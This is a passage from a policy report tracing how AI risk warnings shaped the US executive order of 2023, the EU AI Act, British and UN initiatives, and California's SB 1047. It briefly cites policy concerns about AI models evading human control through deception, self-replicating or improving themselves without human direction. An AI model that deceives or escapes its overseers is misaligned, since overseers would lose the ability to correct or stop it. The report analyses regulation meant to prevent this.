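| Montgomery | The riskiest uses, such as elections | Assess the impact and disclose training data and performance | Mostly existing regulators |

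Altman went much further than most people who raise an alarm, since he proposed when a rule should apply, what it should require and who should check compliance. But he did not say what level of capability would require a licence, and he told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need one. His written proposal was also softer. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", and registering a model is a much lighter duty than getting permission to release it. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most advanced systems and restrict their release, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

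The third warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence calls preventing human extinction by AI a "global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Because the statement proposed no remedy, people building the technology could sign it alongside some of their strongest critics.

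### Where the order's text came from

Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had already met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, before the statement appeared. On 21 July the White House announced that those four companies, with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had made promises, and that it was drafting an executive order. The announcement is in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

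Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. The companies promised to test major new models internally and with outside experts, to guard their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), and to publish reports on each model's capabilities and limits. The model-specific commitments applied only to systems more powerful than any then on the market. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that the promises did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action".

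Also in July, 24 researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), then the most detailed proposal for regulating such models. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that governments needed ways to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

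The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), has close counterparts in these documents and in existing government programmes:

| Part of the order | Earlier source or close match |
|---|---|
| It covers models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control | Three of the four dangerous abilities listed by Anderljung and colleagues |
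| Reporting starts above 10²⁶ operations | An example in the same paper's appendix |
| Companies report tests on biological weapons, hacking, tool use and self-replication | The companies' July commitments |
| Companies report how they protect model weights | The companies' July commitments |
| The government writes testing guidelines | NIST, the federal standards institute, which had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 |
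| The government can demand the reports | The Defense Production Act of 1950 |

The wording is sometimes nearly identical. The researchers worried about models evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order has the same phrase with "or" in place of "and". The main item on their list that the order left out was personalised disinformation. These parallels do not prove that officials copied the paper, because the same small group of researchers, companies and officials discussed these risks all year, and both documents may have drawn on earlier work. But the ideas were in print by July at the latest, so the White House did not have to invent them.

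The researchers had been much more tentative than the order, which turned a figure from their appendix into a legal trigger less than four months later. They offered 10²⁶ as an example, estimated that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone, and wrote that "we do not have a definite recommendation". They also thought their definition was not precise enough for regulation.

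The order dealt with this uncertainty by making the threshold temporary. Its figures applied until the Commerce Department defined which models and computing clusters were covered, a definition the department was to update regularly. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The order was much weaker on enforcement. It required no licence and gave nobody the power to stop a release. Companies had to send in their test results, but no inspector had to repeat the tests. The penalty came from the Defense Production Act, under which a person who wilfully refuses a lawful demand for information faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, a negligible sum for a company spending $100 million on one training run.

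Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that presidents could direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that the 2023 executive order stretched the Act beyond its purpose, because earlier presidents had used it for tangible shortages and production crises. But the Commerce Department had long used the Act to survey companies about defence supply chains, and the order's reporting duty is closer to a survey than to an order to produce something. No court ruled on whether this use of the Act was lawful while the order was in force. The weak legal basis probably also limited the order's content, since a law that lets officials collect information gives little support to a licensing system.

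### Reaching 10²⁶ operations

The number is easier to judge in terms of machines and time. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that each one achieves 40% of that, or 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. A company with 50,000 such chips would then reach the threshold as follows:

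50,000 × 4×10¹⁴ = 2×10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (2×10¹⁹) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

With 10,000 chips the same run would take 289 days, longer than most companies would want to wait. In practice, the threshold therefore applied to companies that could assemble tens of thousands of the best chips. No model on the market was known to have used that much computation. The order set a lower threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, which the 50,000 chips would pass in about 83 minutes.

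The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report it, whatever they used it for. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre. The 50,000 chips have a theoretical maximum of 5×10¹⁹, so their owner would have had to report the model trained on them but not the cluster itself.

Anderljung and colleagues liked such a threshold partly because a company that can pay for so much computing can also afford to comply. But they pointed out that as algorithms improve, the same computation produces a more capable model, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by a set formula, as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. They also noted that someone could take a freely available model from just below the threshold and train it further.

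### The Senate asks for advice

The Senate heard the same warnings and consulted more advisers, but it did not produce a comprehensive law. Between September and December 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 company heads, researchers, union leaders and campaigners. The press and public could not attend, which senators in both parties criticised. At the first forum Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand.

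That agreement did not extend to any particular rule. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and development. On safety, it encouraged committees to work out when the government should require pre-release testing of models. A drafter would have to answer that question before writing anything else, and Altman and Marcus had both proposed answers a year earlier. The Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive AI statute.

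Kingdon's theory would have predicted more action from the Senate, since the problem was prominent, both parties were interested, and an outline of a solution existed. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the subcommittee that had questioned Altman, published a one-page framework in September 2023 that included licences and an independent oversight body, but the full Senate never voted on it. Baumgartner and Jones's idea of institutional friction better explains why the president acted and the Senate did not. Biden could adopt an uncertain threshold and let officials revise it. Schumer needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the Republican-controlled House, and the cooperation of committees that each had a claim to part of the subject. His forums gave senators more information but did not remove these obstacles.

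### Revocation and what outlived it

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and remove whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

The compulsory parts of the order disappeared first. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports from companies above the thresholds, but it had not made the rule final. Several less coercive parts survived:

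- **Testing body.** In late 2023 the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to carry out much of the order's testing work. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it as the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing.
- **Guidance.** NIST's 2024 supplement to its risk framework, on AI that generates text and images, remained available to any company that wanted it.
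- **Government use.** Federal agencies kept the chief AI officers that the order had told them to appoint.
- **The threshold.** California and New York used 10²⁶ operations in their own laws on frontier models.

The companies' promises of July 2023 were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the revocation did not end them either, though they remained unenforceable.

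The measures that survived had staff or useful documents, or were taken up in state law. The reporting duty depended on the order alone, and by the time the White House issued a new AI order in 2026, the federal government had gone more than a year without that requirement.

### Did the warnings serve the companies?

Many critics suspected that AI companies were raising the alarm for their own benefit. A licence costs a large company little compared with its revenue but may keep out a start-up or a university that gives its models away. Talk of extinction also makes the product sound powerful. Senator Dick Durbin told the witnesses in May 2023 that he couldn't recall large corporations pleading for regulation before. Signé describes later work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can draw attention to some issues over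 others, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research.

The order's sources give this criticism some support, since the companies helped write the July promises and employed several of the researchers who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper itself warned that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies and that rules based on industry expertise might favour industry. It recommended seeking detailed advice from universities and civil society first.

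Still, the order did not give the companies a barrier to competition, since it created no licence and its threshold spared small developers. The pause proposed in the open letter would have hurt the leading companies most. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the extinction statement, and Hinton had just left Google to speak more freely. A danger can also be real when a company has a commercial motive for supporting regulation, as it was when DuPont supported limits on CFCs.

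In Senate testimony in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with Altman's 2023 call for a licensing agency. Neither a wish to shut out rivals nor sincere concern about danger easily explains the change, because the rivals were getting stronger and the models more capable. The simplest explanation may be political, since both the White House and the Senate majority were hostile to new rules in 2025.

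### Did they crowd out present harms?

The second objection came mainly from researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. The pause letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They publicly objected that the letter drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from companies that were already exploiting workers and spreading biased systems.

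The Future of Life Institute's staff replied in their FAQs that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive" and cited their support for European AI law and for action against misleading AI claims. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued similarly in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should address malicious use and misinformation as well as the risk to human existence.

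Warnings about future AI dangers do not appear to have drawn much attention away from present harms in 2023. At the May hearing, senators asked about songwriters' rights, false information about polling places, the survival of local newspapers and the treatment of languages other than English. The order's eight guiding principles include workers' rights, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The critics have a stronger case on the form of the rules, because the order's immediate duties on companies concerned future dangerous models and large computing clusters, while most of its provisions on present harms were instructions to agencies.

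Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

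This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, who have few hearing days and must choose which bill to take up. A few headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

### Does talk of extinction move people?

Being worried is different from being willing to do something, and here extinction does badly. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported on a pre-registered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. Some of the scores were:

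| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction ranked last among the harms tested. The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably scores the harms relative to one another, and extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured some behaviour as well as intentions.

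The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. It found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction were becoming more common. This does not show that the warnings backfired, because people may have grown used to tools they now use every day, and a change in the question or sample could explain part of the fall. The same research found that 70% wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, so answers may depend heavily on whether a question is about a distant catastrophe or a decision that affects the respondent. Respondents worried most about AI replacing human relationships, followed by job loss.

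Philip Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), offer three psychological explanations for why people don't respond to warnings of extinction. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they see no connection between an extinction scenario and their own lives. Campaigners have had a similar experience. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is not quite fair, because marching takes more effort than signing, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, collected 134,015 signatures, more than four times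 as many as the pause letter.

None of this made much difference in 2023, because the order did not depend on a mass movement. The people who signed the letters were trying to reach officials, and a president could act without a vote. Keeping a rule in place is harder. Polls find wide support for regulation. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But few voters had a personal stake in whether the Commerce Department received a report on a 10²⁶-operation training run, and Trump could revoke the order with almost no political risk.

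## The European Union, Britain and the United Nations: the same alarm in three settings

Officials in Brussels, London and New York read the same open letters in 2023 as the White House did, but their work on AI was at different stages. The European Union was two years into writing a law on AI. The British government was about to announce that it did not need one. The United Nations had no body whose main job was AI.

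### A bill that was already moving

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use and would ban a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour. "High-risk" uses, such as choosing between job applicants, would face heavy requirements, and most other uses would face almost none. A model like GPT-4 has no single use, so the scheme had no obvious place for it. The Council, which represents the member governments, started to fill this gap before the 2023 warnings. Its December 2022 version covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the details later.

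The pause letter came out while the European Parliament was settling its own version of the AI Act. In April 2023 a dozen members working on the act, including its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published a reply. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its core message. They also promised rules for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many purposes. In June the Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a text requiring developers of such models to reduce foreseeable risks and register the models in an EU database.

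The members went from letter to legal text in twelve weeks, far faster than any committee in Washington. Their job was easier because the bill already had a legal basis (the EU's power to set common rules for its single market), a system of regulators and a scale of fines. They only had to add a new class of company and say what it must do.

### France, Germany and Italy object

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, the EU's three largest economies tried to remove most of this. France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the danger lay in how people used AI, not in the underlying technology. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that hoped to compete with American firms, and both companies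 had lobbied against strict rules.

Supporters of the rules replied that a small firm building a product on someone else's model cannot inspect how that model was trained or repair its faults. If the law covered only how models are used, that firm would carry the legal risk for problems only the developer could fix.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", have the heavier safety duties. The three governments got their codes, but as a way of complying with binding duties. The division into two classes probably spared the European start-ups the heavier duties at first. European elections were due in June 2024, so if the talks had failed, the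 act might have had to wait for a new Parliament. That gave every side a reason to compromise, much as the court's deadline did in the ozone talks.

### What 10²⁵ operations decides

The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That is a tenth of the figure in the American order of 2023. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example, each achieving 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach it quickly:

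10²⁵ ÷ (2×10¹⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or about 6 days

With 10,000 chips the run would take 29 days, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest model on the market at the time, at about 2×10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was just low enough to include it. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission likewise says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and it expects the list of those models to change.

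The American threshold was a simple trigger, whereas the European rule can still work if its threshold catches too many models or too few. A developer whose model is above the threshold may show from the model's actual abilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The act also requires the Commission to amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*.

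The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late 2026. If the compute used to train leading systems has kept doubling every six months since the deal, the largest runs are 64 times bigger, which makes the right to contest the presumption more important than in 2023.

The Commission's guidelines use a second, lower threshold to identify general-purpose models. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the changed model if its changes used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

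### The code that filled in the duties

The systemic-risk duties fill only a few lines of the act. A developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These lines leave room for disagreement about how much testing is enough, so the act called for a code of practice to settle such questions.

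Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 warnings, was one of the chairs. Warnings are seldom linked to rules this directly, by a person who helped with both.

The code came out in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security to the most advanced. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets out which risks it will accept, then sends the AI Office, a branch of the Commission, a report on each new model. Four dangers always need analysis: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm:

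| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, objecting that the code went beyond the act. Companies that refuse must still comply with the law, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers may show compliance by other adequate means. In practice, they must persuade the AI Office that their own methods are as good as the code's.

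Developers therefore still write many of their own obligations, as they do under California's SB 53, but in Europe the regulator can judge the result.

### Enforcement on time, delays elsewhere

The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and remove models from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Refusing to hand over information is enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

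The office is small for the job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

The office's powers took effect days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and called on the office to use its powers more actively. On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of them, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office was very cooperative during the one-year grace period but now expects companies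 to have their documents ready. He adds that it asked extra questions of companies whose models carry systemic risk.

The EU delayed other parts of the act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a narrower delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU law. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The change postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products from August 2027 to August 2028.

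The Commission had proposed the delayed rules in 2021, before the alarm, while the rules that the alarm helped to produce kept their date. One reason is that the older rules depend on more people. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would turn the legal requirements into procedures. National authorities also have to enforce most of the older rules, and Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the point of contact. The rules on general-purpose models needed one office in Brussels and a code that was already published.

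The omnibus also shows how legislators add new provisions to a bill already under consideration, even one meant to loosen the law. They used it to add a ninth practice to the act's list of prohibitions: AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026.

### Britain builds an institute

On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, the British government published a white paper subtitled "a pro-innovation approach". It proposed no new law and left existing regulators to apply five general principles, such as fairness and safety, within their own fields.

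Seven months later the government was warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, announced a world summit in June and held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There he launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce with a £100 million budget.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the change to ideas. The paper examines how policymakers framed AI after the release of ChatGPT and its rivals, and finds that Britain shifted its approach in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. The dates fit this explanation well. Between March and November the government received no new legal powers and no disaster happened, but the policy image of AI changed from a source of growth to a possible danger. The heads of AI companies were among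 those who promoted the new image.

The shift stopped short of a law, which the crisis framing does not explain. Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate something it did not yet understand. An institute suited that position because it needed only a budget and good recruits, not a vote in Parliament or agreement on thresholds. It partly settled who would do the checking, but there was still no duty for it to check compliance with.

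### The bill that never came

Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won a large majority, but the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's programme, said only that ministers would "seek to establish" suitable legislation. Ministers spoke of making the companies' voluntary promises binding and giving the institute a basis in law. The government delayed its consultation from autumn 2024 into the following year and never published a bill. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, to stress crime and national security.

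Institutional friction is a poor explanation here. A British government with a large majority can pass a law more easily than almost any other democratic government, while the EU needed a majority of the Parliament and the agreement of most member states. Kingdon's theory explains more. The government had promised a law without a text, as Øvald's version of the theory allows, and the politics changed before anyone settled the content. In January 2025 President Trump took office and cancelled the American order, and British ministers were by then looking to AI for economic growth. The government had not published a bill. One published in autumn 2024 might have survived these changes, since the European act did.

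In September 2026, a parliamentary committee renewed the demand for a law. That month the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director wrote to Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making an AI model act consistently as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter, which also described how much companies already rely on AI to develop new models. The next day Burnham told a committee of senior members of Parliament that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human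 direction.

The remedy is to be a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

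The second and third are close to duties, and the other two describe a result without saying how to reach it. None of the four has a threshold, a penalty or a named inspector. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which may supply some of the missing detail. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the budget added £500 million for testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services.

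Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a fair case for this order, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. A British law would reach them only when they sell in Britain, and a company might respond by releasing its models there later.

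The case against it is stronger. Britain would still need to pass the bill afterwards to bind any company, and the ozone talks suggest that a domestic law helps a negotiator. American officials in those talks had a statute and a court deadline behind them, while Burnham has neither.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that the effort needs the United States and China on board. Both belong to the G20, as does Russia, and the G20 works by consensus. Nine days before Burnham spoke, Russia had helped strip the word "prohibitions" from the autonomous weapons text in Geneva.

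*Breaking the deadlock* (2026), an earlier Chatham House report, recommended that governments give their AI institutes formal powers to act in a crisis, with the triggers fixed in advance. Britain could do this alone. Like Kingdon, Chatham House argues that the opportunities a crisis creates do not last. Britain had such an opportunity in November, when a cyberattack, probably carried out with the help of AI tools, hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The government promised an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. As with the European alarm of 2023, the attack led to an amendment because a bill was already in progress.

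### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the Bletchley summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the first international declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. They warned that such systems might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together and to meet again. The declaration created no duties, but it led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired.

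At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris programme included no follow-up with the companies, as RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* points out. Vice President JD Vance opened a speech there by saying that AI safety was not the subject. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, which Britain said lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.

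The host governments had changed the subject. Bletchley was a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit, and New Delhi, in February 2026, an "impact" summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the early results to the series' unusual format and regular schedule. De Zoete, who now directs the British institute, is one of the paper's 30 authors. But each host sets its own agenda, so nobody had the job of checking the previous summit's promises. The Montreal Protocol's members, by contrast, had to report figures every year.

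The Seoul promises lasted longer outside the summits. The EU's code and SB 53 both made the safety framework their central duty, so regulators and legislators required what the summits had only invited companies to do.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Britain helped negotiate it, and Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) traces Britain's role back to work that the Alan Turing Institute began with the Council in 2020. Because drafting began before the alarm of 2023, the treaty deals mainly with rights and hardly at all with catastrophe.

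### Four appeals in fourteen months

Between September 2025 and November 2026, prominent people issued four more international appeals:

| Appeal | What it asks for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement, by the end of 2026, on things AI must never do, with strong enforcement | No agreement, with less than four weeks left |
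| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No country had adopted the ban |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | A voluntary text with a growing list of signers |
| Guterres's call, November 2026 | A multilateral framework for managing AI risks, within a year | Talks had yet to begin |

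More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, backed the call for red lines when the journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. Unusually, it set a deadline, but the signers left governments to choose the lines. Diplomats had already been discussing autonomous weapons, an obvious candidate, for more than a decade.

The superintelligence statement is closer to a rule than the pause letter was, because it sets conditions for ending the ban. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how an inspector would recognise a project aimed at superintelligence before it succeeded. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

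The Paris Call began with six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Two weeks later President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as supporters. Support may have grown quickly because the call demands so little of those who sign.

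### Guterres's year

The United Nations had been building institutions more than rules. In 2024 an advisory body recommended a small UN office for AI and an exchange for technical standards. In 2025 the General Assembly instead created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles the expert network that Haas credits with the ozone treaty, except that governments set it up before its members had agreed on a remedy. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July, and 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

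UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global AI safety framework on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. It should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation, and help for countries that could not otherwise take part, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants had earned trust because governments held them to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

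These headings cover several of the six questions, which is more than most alarms do, but there are no answers under them yet. The timetable is also tight, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December and the second Dialogue does not meet until May 2027, halfway through the year he allowed. A successor would have to take up the proposal and find governments willing to draft it.

The two most practical ideas at the Barbados summit need no worldwide agreement. Macron proposed requiring companies to accept the Paris Call's principles before selling in a country's market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted governments that buy AI to be able to cut off the model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". Any country can write such a term into its contracts, though a seller may refuse to accept it from a small one. The EU, with a market of 450 million people, has more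 bargaining power, and its AI Act already lets it order a model off sale.

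## California and New York, 2024–2026: a vetoed bill and the laws that followed

The EU has power over AI companies because of the size of its market, while California has it because so many of them are based there. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. He wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which addressed the same dangers with much lighter duties. New York passed a stronger law and then rewrote it to resemble California's.

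### Who wrote SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose it and often help to write it. One sponsor of this bill was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 22-word statement on extinction eight months earlier. The statement proposed no remedy, but within a year its organisers had helped to write a detailed one.

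The bill reused the compute thresholds in President Biden's executive order. Wiener presented the bill as a "commonsense measure" that turned the large companies' existing commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

### SB 1047 clause by clause

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The cost test would have kept small companies out as computing became cheaper, which a compute threshold alone does not do. If a run of 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer would have to use more than twice as many operations before the law applied. A company that further trained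 someone else's covered model would also have taken on the bill's duties if it used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and write a safety protocol that included tests for whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a poorly supervised model; and other harms of similar gravity. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy.

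Developers would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model and its derivatives. Many critics feared that this would end the release of open models, whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can switch off copies on other people's machines. The final wording covered only copies under the developer's control. Developers of open models still had reason to worry, since they would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk.

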